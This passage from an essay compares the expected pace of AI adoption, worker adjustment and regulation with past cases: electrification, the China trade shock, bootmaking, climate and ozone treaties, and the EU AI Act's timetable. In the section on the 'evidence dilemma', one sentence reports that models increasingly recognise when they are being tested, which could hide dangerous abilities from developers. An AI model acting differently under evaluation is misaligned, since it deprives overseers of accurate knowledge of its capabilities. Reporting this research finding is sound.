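Few firms have reorganised around AI. In May 2026, only 14 percent of employees in organisations that had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done in their organisation. That is about 7 percent of all employees. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in a summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that 57 percent of firms with AI use it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to help people with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones.

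In Gallup's May survey, 65 percent of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* puts the share at 45 percent among people who used AI for one or two purposes and 90 percent among those who used it for seven or more. Wider use may not be the cause of the higher share, because people who find AI useful will also find more uses for it. In November, Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in how much they collaborated.

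Eight in ten respondents to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) said AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit was about the same as a year earlier. People may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on work that earns the company nothing. Competition could also force firms to pass their savings on to customers, in which case society would gain even though profits stayed flat. Lichtenberg concludes that AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution.

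### Slow diffusion or an early part of a faster curve

People who expect slow diffusion can compare today's offices with factories under group drive. In their view, firms have gained little from AI because they added it to existing jobs without reorganising the work, much as factory owners attached motors to existing shafts and kept the old layout. They can also point to McKinsey's survey, in which only 12 percent of respondents reported scaling up agents in IT and 3 percent in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. They can conclude that the years of reorganising have barely begun, and that the rapid growth in daily use shows only that chatbots are easy to start using.

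The same figures are changing fast, which gives some support to the view that AI will change faster than institutions can adapt. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the share of large organisations scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, though among smaller ones it stayed at 22 percent. Firms have also gone from overestimating their future use of AI to underestimating it. A government study described by TechInformed found that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025 their forecasts were nearly exact, and the latest census figure is 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted six months earlier.

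Both views predict flat profits at this stage, so flat profits can't show which is right. American factories showed little benefit from electricity for decades, then improved rapidly in almost every industry in the 1920s. Productivity figures from 1915 gave no sign of that improvement, but a technology that never raised productivity much would have produced the same early figures.

David and Wright warned against using electrification as a forecast. In the late twentieth century, computers were spreading through the American economy at almost the same rate as electric motors had between 1899 and 1914. They thought this was probably a coincidence, and that what followed would depend on decisions firms and governments had not yet made. The same caution applies to the eight years in the table above.

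The most useful missing figure is how quickly firms are reorganising. The surveys track the growth in daily use, but they have only one measurement of the share who strongly agree that AI has transformed their workplace, which is 14 percent. If that share stays near its present level while daily use doubles, that will support the case for slow diffusion. If it rises as fast as daily use, firms could reorganise around AI in about a decade, compared with the thirty years factories took to reorganise around electricity.

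Comparing new firms with old ones would give an earlier signal, as it did in North Carolina. If companies founded around AI produce far more per worker than established rivals and grow quickly, the economy could reorganise even while most existing firms hardly change. That would be harder on workers than slow reorganisation within existing firms, because a firm that loses its customers to a newcomer may have no other jobs to move its staff into.

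## How long workers take to adjust: the China trade shock and AI

During the China trade shock, the rapid growth of Chinese imports from the 1990s to about 2010, many American factory workers who lost their jobs did not move to growing industries or to other towns. Economists had expected workers to adjust fairly smoothly in these ways. Researchers have since followed the affected places and people for almost two decades, and their studies provide some of the best evidence on how long workers take to adjust when demand for their work falls quickly.

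### Measuring exposure to Chinese imports

The value of American imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, after allowing for inflation. To find out what this did to workers, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared places that made the same goods as China with places that did not. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that share a local labour market. For each zone and industry they calculated

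zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in Chinese imports of its goods ÷ all workers in the zone

and added up the results across industries. Suppose a zone employs 2 percent of America's toy makers, and imports of Chinese toys grow by $5 billion. The zone's portion is $100 million. If it has 50,000 workers, toys add $2,000 per worker to its exposure.

Comparing exposure with job losses would understate the harm. When Americans want more furniture, both imports and sales by American factories may rise, which hides the effect of competition. Autor and colleagues therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict exposure in the United States. If Chinese toys sold better in all these countries at once, the cause was probably a change in China rather than American demand.

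Autor and colleagues found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.6 percentage points. If the zone in the example above had 70,000 working-age people, it would lose more than 800 manufacturing jobs. Without the correction for American demand, the estimate was less than a third as large. They also checked whether the exposed zones were already in decline. Manufacturing employment in these zones had done slightly better than in others in the 1970s and hardly any worse in the 1980s.

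The more cautious estimate in "The China Syndrome" is that Chinese competition eliminated about 1.5 million US manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, roughly a fifth of the decline in manufacturing employment. This national figure is less certain than the paper's comparison between commuting zones because it assumes that the jobs lost in exposed zones did not move elsewhere in the country.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that employment rates and income per head in exposed zones were still lower in 2019, although the shock had levelled off by 2010. They add that average real income appears to have fallen outright in a substantial fraction of zones, even on generous estimates of what people saved by buying cheaper goods.

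### Places recovered, but mostly with other workers

Employment in a town can recover because laid-off workers find new jobs or because other people take those jobs. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by linking payroll records from 43 states to census and tax data and following individuals from 2000 to 2019. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and most of the growth in imports from China came in the next six years.

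The table compares a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average zone. The figures are percentages of the working-age population in 2000:

| Effect on the number of jobs | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| All other industries | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Total | −0.3 | +2.1 |

The manufacturing loss by 2019 equaled about one job in seven. Growth in other industries more than made up for it, but only after 2010. Even then, the share of working-age residents with a job was about one percentage point lower than it would have been with average exposure, because the population had grown faster than employment.

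People who were under 18 in 2000 contributed most to the recovery, adding 2.4 points to employment outside manufacturing. Adults who had not held a job in the sample in 2000, many of them immigrants, added another point to total employment. Former manufacturing workers who changed industry within their zone accounted for only 0.2 points. More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. These industries tend to pay less than manufacturing, even for similar workers.

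Autor and colleagues also looked separately at people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, their employment rate was nearly one percentage point lower in the more exposed zone, but most of this gap had closed by 2019. However, these workers never fully recovered their lost earnings, and those who had started in the bottom or middle third of earners became less likely to reach the top third. In the middle group, this happened mostly to people who stayed in manufacturing in the same zone, so a count of layoffs would have missed much of the harm. In Levy Yeyati's model, most of the lasting damage comes from people giving up work, but in these zones much of it fell on people who kept working for less.

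The exposed workers also became less likely to take jobs in other zones. Some may have been unable to afford a move or may have wanted to stay near family. Falling house prices gave people another reason to stay, and some of the places they might have moved to were also suffering from Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues could not tell which explanation mattered most.

They describe the adjustment as generational. The mix of jobs in exposed places changed mainly through the choices of people starting their careers, while older workers stayed where they were and aged. This was true of the decline as well as the recovery, with more than half of the fall in manufacturing employment by 2019 coming from fewer young people entering the industry. At the ordinary rate of retirement, nearly half the workforce turns over in nineteen years, so a town's employment figures can recover even if the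 workers who lost out never do.

The China shock ran at about the pace of the compressed AI transition. China supplied 0.7 percent of the manufactured goods that Americans used in 1991, 2.0 percent in 2000 and 7.9 percent in 2007, after which its share levelled off. If the share grew steadily between those dates, it went from 10 to 90 percent of its total increase in about ten years, from 1996 to 2006. Counting from 2001, the adaptation lag was more than a decade for employment in the exposed places and at least eighteen years for the earnings of many of the original workers.

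### The dispute over net job losses

Trade also creates jobs in firms that export. Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019), in *US exports and employment*, counted exports as well as imports. They compared industries and found that the United States gained a net 379,000 jobs between 1991 and 2011. When they compared commuting zones instead, they found a net loss of 68,000 jobs, with a wide range of uncertainty. The 2017 version of the paper gave separate results for 1991 to 2007 and found a net loss of 200,000 to 300,000 jobs in that period.

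The economist Michael Strain breaks the 2019 estimate down by period in National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the “China Shock”* (2024). Between 1999 and 2011, when Chinese imports grew fastest, import competition eliminated 533,000 jobs and exports added 411,000, a net loss of about 120,000. The overall gain therefore came from the 1990s.

The estimated effect on jobs also depends on which trade one counts. Feenstra and Sasahara (2017), in *The ‘China Shock’, Exports and U.S. Employment*, compared American goods exports to all countries with imports from China alone and found a net gain of 1.7 million jobs between 1995 and 2011. When they compared goods exports with goods imports from all countries, they found a net loss, but including services produced a net gain again.

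Cheaper imports can also help local employers that use them. The economist James Heckman, in *The Real Story of the China Shock*, cites supply-chain research in which employment in exposed regions rose by an average of 1.27 percent once such benefits were included. Autor and colleagues, by contrast, found that by 2010 other industries had replaced only about 60 percent of the lost manufacturing jobs. Both findings could be right, because comparing regions leaves out any benefit that reached all of them equally.

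This dispute matters more for trade policy than for estimating how fast people adjust. A new job at an exporter in one state does not restore the earnings of a laid-off furniture maker in another. Strain thinks the public debate has exaggerated the job losses, but he accepts that workers found it harder to change industries, and were less willing to move, than many economists had believed. He expects both lessons to apply to AI. He also notes that the 2008 financial crisis probably made this adjustment much harder, since at its worst there were as many as six unemployed people for every vacancy. Workers who lose their jobs to AI in a strong economy might find new ones sooner.

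### Why some technologies wait for a new generation

Chinese imports mainly took work away from American manufacturers, while a new technology also increases demand for some kinds of work. How quickly people benefit depends on whether they can do that work. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods in American history, using census data on men aged 16 to 64. The first began in 1900, when electricity and the assembly line were changing manufacturing, and the second in 1980, as computers and communications technology spread.

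In the manufacturing period after 1900, employment in the occupations that benefited grew quickly, and men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men. After 1980, pay in the occupations that used computers most rose within a decade, but their share of employment hardly grew until after 2000, and nearly all of the growth came from younger men. Over about forty years, the response of men under 30 was 124 percent larger than that of older men, compared with 21 percent in the manufacturing period.

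Slow adoption by employers does not explain this well, because pay for people with computer skills would then have risen slowly too. Instead it rose early, which suggests that employers wanted these workers in the 1980s and could not find enough of them.

Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skill specificity, which is how much the skills a new technology requires differ from those people already use. They rated occupations by how much manual, routine and cognitive work each involved. The manufacturing jobs that grew after 1900 were similar to other jobs of the time. In Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?*, Adão gives the example of a farm labourer who could learn factory work in weeks or months. The jobs that grew after 1980 were much less like most people's work at the time.

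In a model by Adão and colleagues, a new technology first raises pay in the jobs that use it. If experienced workers can do those jobs, they move into them and the pay gap closes. If they cannot, the gap stays open, which gives young people a reason to learn the skills. The economy then adjusts only as fast as trained young people replace retiring workers, and most of the benefits go to later generations. In the model, making it substantially easier for experienced workers to switch reduced the welfare loss from slow adjustment by a third.

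The explanation rests on only two periods, and the ratings of job content come from modern data because nothing comparable exists for 1900. But other obstacles to changing jobs were probably worse in the early period, when many people had to leave the countryside for a city, and workers still adjusted faster. Old buildings and machines may therefore have delayed the benefits of electricity more than a shortage of suitable workers did.

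Adão and his co-authors think it is too early to say which pattern AI will follow. AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language might help many people do more with the skills they have, which would favour rapid adjustment. But being able to use AI will not help an accountant much if AI does the accounts and the growing occupations are nursing and electrical work. The speed of adjustment then depends on how much the growing jobs resemble the ones that are disappearing.

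### How fast an occupation can shrink without layoffs

English bootmaking shows how gentle adjustment can be when it happens from one generation to the next. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, which describes research by the economic historian Hillary Vipond, about 220,000 people made boots in 1851. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and workers using the new methods could make more than four times as many boots. Boots became cheaper, so people bought more of them, and the industry still employed about 213,000 people in 1911.

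Vipond reports, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), that 152,000 craft jobs in bootmaking disappeared and 144,000 jobs in new occupations appeared. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs, because the craft shrank mainly as young men stopped entering it. Even so, thousands of workers in at least one district went on strike over the change for more than a year. Nearly half of the new jobs were in two counties, Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, so young people elsewhere had to move or choose another trade.

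About two thirds of the craft jobs disappeared in a little over fifty years, or roughly 2 percent of the remaining jobs each year. About 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so the craft could shrink at that speed without layoffs. An occupation that lost half its jobs to AI would often shrink much faster. On the S-curve, the peak loss would be 1.8 percent of the original workforce a year in the gradual transition, 5.5 percent in the compressed one and 18 percent in the fast one. Retirement could absorb the losses only in the gradual transition. Some people also leave by choice, but Lehr and Restrepo's estimate for disrupted routine jobs, 2.7 percent a year, is hardly higher than the retirement rate.

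Vipond told Platypus Economics that the pace mattered because it let older bootmakers finish their careers in the trade. If AI moves much faster, such a gentle adjustment may be much harder.

Earlier in the industrial revolution, the mechanisation of spinning did far more harm. Past & Present's *A historical episode of job destroying technology* estimates that about 8 percent of Britain's population, some 700,000 people, worked as hand spinners in 1770. Most of them were women. The growing factory districts did not offer enough new work to replace the lost jobs, and widespread unemployment and underemployment lasted until at least the 1830s. Bootmakers had an advantage because their own industry created almost as many jobs as it destroyed. Without those new jobs, a slow transition would have helped them less.

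### Comparing exposure to trade and to AI

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, argued in June 2026 that AI would probably do less damage than the China shock. EIG's *AI versus the China Shock* compares the workers and places most exposed to each:

| | China trade shock | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers highly exposed | 5% | Less than 1% to 27%, depending on the definition |
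| Exposure of the ten most exposed commuting zones | 5.8 times the average | 1.2 times the average |
| Typical education of exposed workers | High school or less | Bachelor's degree or higher |
| Exposed workers in the top third of earners | About a third | 43% to nearly two thirds |

For trade, EIG counted about 6 million workers, all in manufacturing, in industries where Chinese imports grew by at least 15 percentage points relative to the industry's output. For AI, EIG used ratings of which tasks AI could help people finish in half the time or less. The 27 percent figure covers workers in occupations where at least half of the tasks meet that standard, and the figure of less than 1 percent covers those in occupations where at least 90 percent do.

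Education and pay affected how well people coped with the China shock. Over sixteen years, low-paid workers in exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings. The highest-paid third lost essentially nothing, because they could move to other firms and industries without large pay cuts. Educated places also tend to recover more easily. Silicon Valley was highly exposed because it made computers, but well-paid jobs in its other industries grew so much that Autor and colleagues excluded it from their 2025 analysis as an outlier.

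Workers should also adjust more easily if job losses are spread evenly across the country. In an ordinary year, about 30 million American jobs disappear through layoffs and business closures, and most of the people who lose them find other work. Adjustment is harder when a single town loses a large share of its jobs, because its shops and restaurants then lose customers. The central bank can cut interest rates when demand falls across the country, but it cannot set a lower rate for one town.

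Education may protect workers less from AI than it did from Chinese imports. Well-paid factory workers could move to other industries because Chinese imports left 82 percent of American workers with no direct exposure. A degree helped partly because employers elsewhere still wanted graduates' skills. A graduate who loses a job to AI may find that AI can also do much of the work in the next job they would look for.

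The benefit of an even spread depends on how many people lose their jobs. If 5 percent of workers in the average zone were highly exposed to Chinese imports, the share in the ten worst-hit zones was about 29 percent. Under EIG's broadest definition, 27 percent of workers in an average zone would be exposed to AI, close to the share in the zones worst hit by imports. This comparison is rough, and exposure to AI may be much less harmful than exposure to imports because many people could keep their jobs while AI did part of the work. But the exposure ratings relied partly on an early version of GPT-4, and the number of exposed workers may have grown as models improved.

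EIG acknowledges that AI could displace people much faster than imports did, since an employer might only have to install an agent. If most of the 27 percent lost their jobs quickly, the fall in spending could be enormous. EIG thinks this unlikely because data centres take time to build, and because rapid growth and government policy would support demand for other workers. But it concedes that a shock that transformed the labour market overnight would take the economy into "uncharted territory", where comparisons with the China shock would be pointless. Its case for an easier adjustment is therefore weaker the faster the transition.

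### The American labour market in late 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). This does not look like mass displacement by AI. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

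The US labour force shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, so the number with jobs must have stayed roughly the same or fallen slightly. An ageing workforce and lower immigration probably explain part of the fall in the labour force. One economist whom Rainey quotes thinks payrolls have stopped growing because almost everyone who wants a job has one. That explanation does not fit the pay data very well, since hourly wages rose by 3 percent while prices rose by 3.7 percent.

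The unemployment rate is a poor measure of how well displaced workers are adjusting, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, as many did in the zones most exposed to Chinese imports. It also doesn't show when someone has moved from a well-paid job to a badly paid one.

Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are also hard to interpret. In a review of recent research, Brookings, an American research organisation, warns that companies are under pressure to show they are using AI. A chief executive may prefer blaming AI to admitting that the company hired too many people after the pandemic. Counts of layoffs can also miss real effects. Most of the craft jobs lost in Victorian bootmaking would not have appeared in such a count, because existing bootmakers stayed and employers took on fewer young men.

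If AI has a similar effect, it should show up first among young workers, but the evidence conflicts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used detailed records from the payroll company ADP. According to Brookings, they found that employment of young workers fell more in occupations highly exposed to AI, while exposure made little difference for older workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a public household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others. That survey is much smaller than the ADP dataset, so it is less suited to studying narrow age groups.

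Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but the decline began in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, such as how much their employers over-hired during the pandemic or how easily people can do the work from home. The payroll study most closely matches the pattern in bootmaking, but it does not establish that AI was the cause.

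Up to the time of the Brookings review, the mix of occupations had been changing about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. This is evidence against a sudden upheaval by then, but it gives little guidance about what comes next, because most firms had hardly begun to reorganise around AI.

Better evidence would come from following the same people for several years, as Autor and colleagues did. Researchers could then see whether young people who fail to get office jobs find other work that pays as well, and whether experienced workers who lose theirs regain their earnings. But with data only up to 2010, Autor and colleagues would have concluded that the exposed places were not recovering. They needed nine more years of records to see that the places had recovered but many of the original workers had not. A fast AI transition would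 go from 10 to 90 percent in three years.

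## How long laws and treaties take: climate policy and AI rules

A legislature might not get a law to protect workers into force before such a fast transition was over. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and treaties usually take longer. Climate policy has a long record of such delays, because governments have been negotiating about climate change since 1988.

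Responding to a problem with a law or treaty takes several steps. Somebody has to notice the problem, governments have to agree to act on it, and a legislature or conference has to turn the agreement into a rule. Officials then need staff and technical standards before they can enforce the rule. Finally, people have to replace equipment or change what they do. These steps are slow for different reasons, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, more money can speed up the hiring of inspectors, but it does not help a parliament that cannot agree.

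### From the 1988 climate panel to today's emissions

Scientists noticed the problem well before governments took it up. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to review the evidence, and it published its first report in 1990. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations that December. Seventeen months later, negotiators adopted the 1992 framework convention, which committed countries to preventing dangerous warming but set no binding limits on emissions.

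Binding limits took much longer. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries to bring their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. It could take effect only after countries that produced at least 55 percent of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide had ratified it. The United States produced more than a third and rejected the protocol in 2001, so the others had to wait for Russia to ratify. The protocol came into force in February 2005. It set no limits for China and other developing countries, where emissions were growing fastest.

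The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, came into force less than eleven months later. Governments could ratify it quickly partly because each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Leaving is also easy, and the United States has done so twice, in 2020 and January 2026.

Even a binding rule may not work properly at first. The European Union passed a law in 2003 that made power stations and factories hold permits for their emissions, and trading began in 2005. Governments had handed out too many permits, and by 2007 a permit was worth almost nothing. The EU had to collect better data and tighten the supply over several years. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the scheme had fallen to about half their 2005 level.

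World emissions have not followed. In 1990 people emitted about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes for this year, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. The uncertainty range runs from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). Much of the projected fall comes from the conflict in Iran, which has reduced oil use. According to Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026), total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, will be higher in 2026 than in any earlier year.

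The planet is now about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. At the present rate, within four years people will have emitted enough to push warming past 1.5°C, the limit governments agreed in Paris to try to keep to. Climate policy has still had some effect. Global Carbon Budget reports that total emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before, and that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. But carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so the planet keeps warming even when emissions stop growing.

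### Why climate rules came slowly

Most of the benefits of cutting emissions come long after the costs. Economists usually discount future benefits, which means counting them for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, $100 of damage avoided in fifty years is worth $14 today. At 1.4 percent, the rate that the economist Nicholas Stern used in a 2006 review for the British government, it is worth about $50. People who agree about the science can therefore disagree about how much to spend now. Elected politicians also have a reason to wait, because the people who would benefit most are too young to vote or not yet born.

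Those who lose from climate policy are also better organised than those who gain. A coal company may lose its whole business, while the benefit of closing it is spread over billions of people who would each hardly notice it. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

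Countries can also benefit from one another's emissions cuts without making any themselves, which economists call free-riding. Suppose that emitting one tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, and that one country suffers 2 percent of that damage. The country gains $2 for every tonne it cuts but pays the full cost. Acting alone in its own interest, it would make only cuts that cost less than $2 a tonne, though the world would gain from any that cost less than $100.

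Equipment that still works slows the change further, as it did in steam-powered factories. A coal power station can run for forty years, so one that opened in 2005, the year the Kyoto Protocol took effect, could still be running in 2045.

### Why the ozone treaty was quicker

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a general convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The protocol came into force in January 1989.

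The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the warning about CFCs, which is not especially fast. Binding limits on greenhouse gases took eighteen years counting from the Charney report, but only nine counting from the creation of the IPCC in 1988. The two treaties differed more in how quickly they took effect after they were agreed. Montreal came into force in sixteen months, compared with seven years for Kyoto, and by 1996 rich countries had ended nearly all CFC production.

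The obstacles to climate policy were all less serious for ozone. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. Replacing CFCs was also much simpler than replacing an energy system. Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States had reason to act even alone, because American officials expected the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, to far exceed the costs. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which discouraged free-riding, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

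Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had conclusively shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They began with a partial cut and agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990, once the evidence was stronger. But the ozone layer is recovering slowly, because the gases stay in the air for decades. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066, almost a century after the first warning.

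### Whether energy transitions must take decades

Researchers disagree about how long the last part of the delay, the physical change, takes. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil argues that replacing one main source of energy with another takes generations. Coal, for example, supplied 5 percent of the world's energy around 1840 and did not reach half until around 1900. Mines, pipelines, ships and engines had to be built, and larger systems took longer to build.

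Benjamin Sovacool replied in *How long will it take?* (2016) that national transitions can be much faster. The Canadian province of Ontario got about a quarter of its electricity from coal in 2003 and none by the end of 2014. Indonesia moved tens of millions of households from kerosene to gas stoves in the few years after 2007. In both cases the government planned the change and pushed it through, whereas no one directed the world's move to coal.

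Grubler, who had measured how fast canals and cars spread, wrote a reply to Sovacool with Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet. They objected that Sovacool had compared unlike things, since a new stove is easier to introduce than a new power system. Several of the quick transitions also used technologies that engineers elsewhere had spent decades developing, so counting from when a technology is ready to buy leaves out most of the delay.

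Solar power gives both sides some support. American engineers demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but solar still supplied only 1.1 percent of the world's electricity in 2015, according to the research group Ember. By 2024 its share had reached 6.9 percent. On the logistic curve, that pace would take solar from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual share in about twenty years, whether that share is half of all electricity or nearly all of it. This is faster than Smil's history would suggest, but it followed the long preparation that Grubler and his colleagues emphasise.

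Batteries have allowed even faster change in some places. In Norway, which taxed petrol cars heavily and electric ones hardly at all, battery-electric cars rose from about an eighth of new car sales in 2014 to 89 percent in 2024. Sales changed at the pace of the compressed AI transition, but only a little over a quarter of the cars on Norwegian roads were electric at the end of 2024, because people kept the cars they already had.

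### Acting before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, cities and people's habits have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which considered dust from untarred roads the worst problem with cars.

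Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce. AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. If governments wait for conclusive data, serious harm may come first. But if they act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, a danger Collingridge's dilemma leaves out. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release and notice them later, even if they test as fast as before.

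The climate and ozone cases suggest that Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency with important exceptions. Governments knew roughly what carbon dioxide would do by 1990, so ignorance explains only a small part of the slow response since then. CFCs had been in use for about half a century by the 1980s, yet governments phased them out because industry could make substitutes at a reasonable cost. A technology is hard to control late in its life mainly when people depend on it and have no substitute. If AI systems came to run a company's accounts, sales and supply chain together, even a regulator who knew exactly what was wrong might find them hard to switch off.

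### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission announced its plans for an AI law in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal focused on particular uses, such as sorting job applications, and had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Negotiations were well under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators had to decide how to treat such models. They reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, with its obligations to follow in stages.

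The first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from these companies, test their models and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on the same day, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone AI systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the industry federation Leaseurope. The first group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports, and the second includes AI in medical devices. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system will therefore wait sixteen months longer for these protections.

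Legislators postponed the duties because companies needed technical standards that spelled out how to comply, and the European standards bodies had not finished them. The Commission's November 2025 draft tied the start of the duties to the standards being ready, according to Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*, but legislators chose fixed dates. Vague duties might have hurt small companies most. The economist Philippe Aghion, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, warns that overregulation hinders start-ups more than large firms. Still, legislators had known about the deadline since 2024, so the delay in writing standards was foreseeable.

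The amending law, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls the first formal set of changes to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. That was eight months after it was proposed, about a fifth of the time the original Act took. European institutions can thus act fairly quickly on a narrow change when a deadline is near. The law also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

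Some other duties began on time. Rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI applied from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. But the law firm VdA notes that providers got until 2 December to mark AI-generated content so that it can be detected, and governments got until August 2027 to set up supervised schemes for testing new AI systems.

The same parts of the delay can be timed for all three cases:

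| Part of the delay | Climate change | Ozone layer | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| From notice of the problem to agreement in principle | 4 years (1988 to 1992) | 11 years (1974 to 1985) | Almost 4 years (February 2020 to December 2023) |
| From that agreement to a binding rule in force | 13 years (to 2005) | 4 years (to 1989) | 8 months (to August 2024) |
| From the rule in force to its first limits | 3 years | 6 months | 6 months for the first bans, 2 years for enforcement on general-purpose models, 3 to 4 years for high-risk uses |
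| Physical change after that | Still under way after 18 years | 6 to 7 years to end most CFC production in rich countries | Short for most software, longer for machinery and medical devices |

The starting dates are judgements, as they were for Ogburn. The EU moved quickly from agreement to law because its institutions can bind all member states without each one ratifying. It has since been slower to write the standards and start enforcement. Money and staff can shorten those parts of the delay.

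AI changed a great deal during those years. When the Commission proposed the Act, OpenAI's latest general-purpose language model was GPT-3. The company released GPT-4 before legislators reached their agreement, GPT-5 before the Commission could enforce the rules, and GPT-6 by late 2026, with many versions in between. Companies choose model names partly for marketing, but these names coincide with real changes in what the models could do. GPT-3 could write a paragraph, while the latest models work as agents for hours.

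The three reference cases show what such a timetable would mean elsewhere. Suppose a legislature proposed a similar law when AI had reached 10 percent of its eventual use, and then took as long as the EU:

| Share of eventual AI use reached when | Gradual (30 years) | Compressed (10 years) | Fast (3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law enters into force (3.3 years) | 15% | 32% | 93% |
| Enforcement on general-purpose models begins (5.3 years) | 19% | 53% | Over 99% |
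| The last high-risk duties apply (7.3 years) | 24% | 73% | Over 99% |

In the gradual case, all the rules would be in place before most of the change happened, but in the fast case, the law would take effect only after nearly everyone who was going to use AI had started.

### Voluntary promises and the call for a global framework

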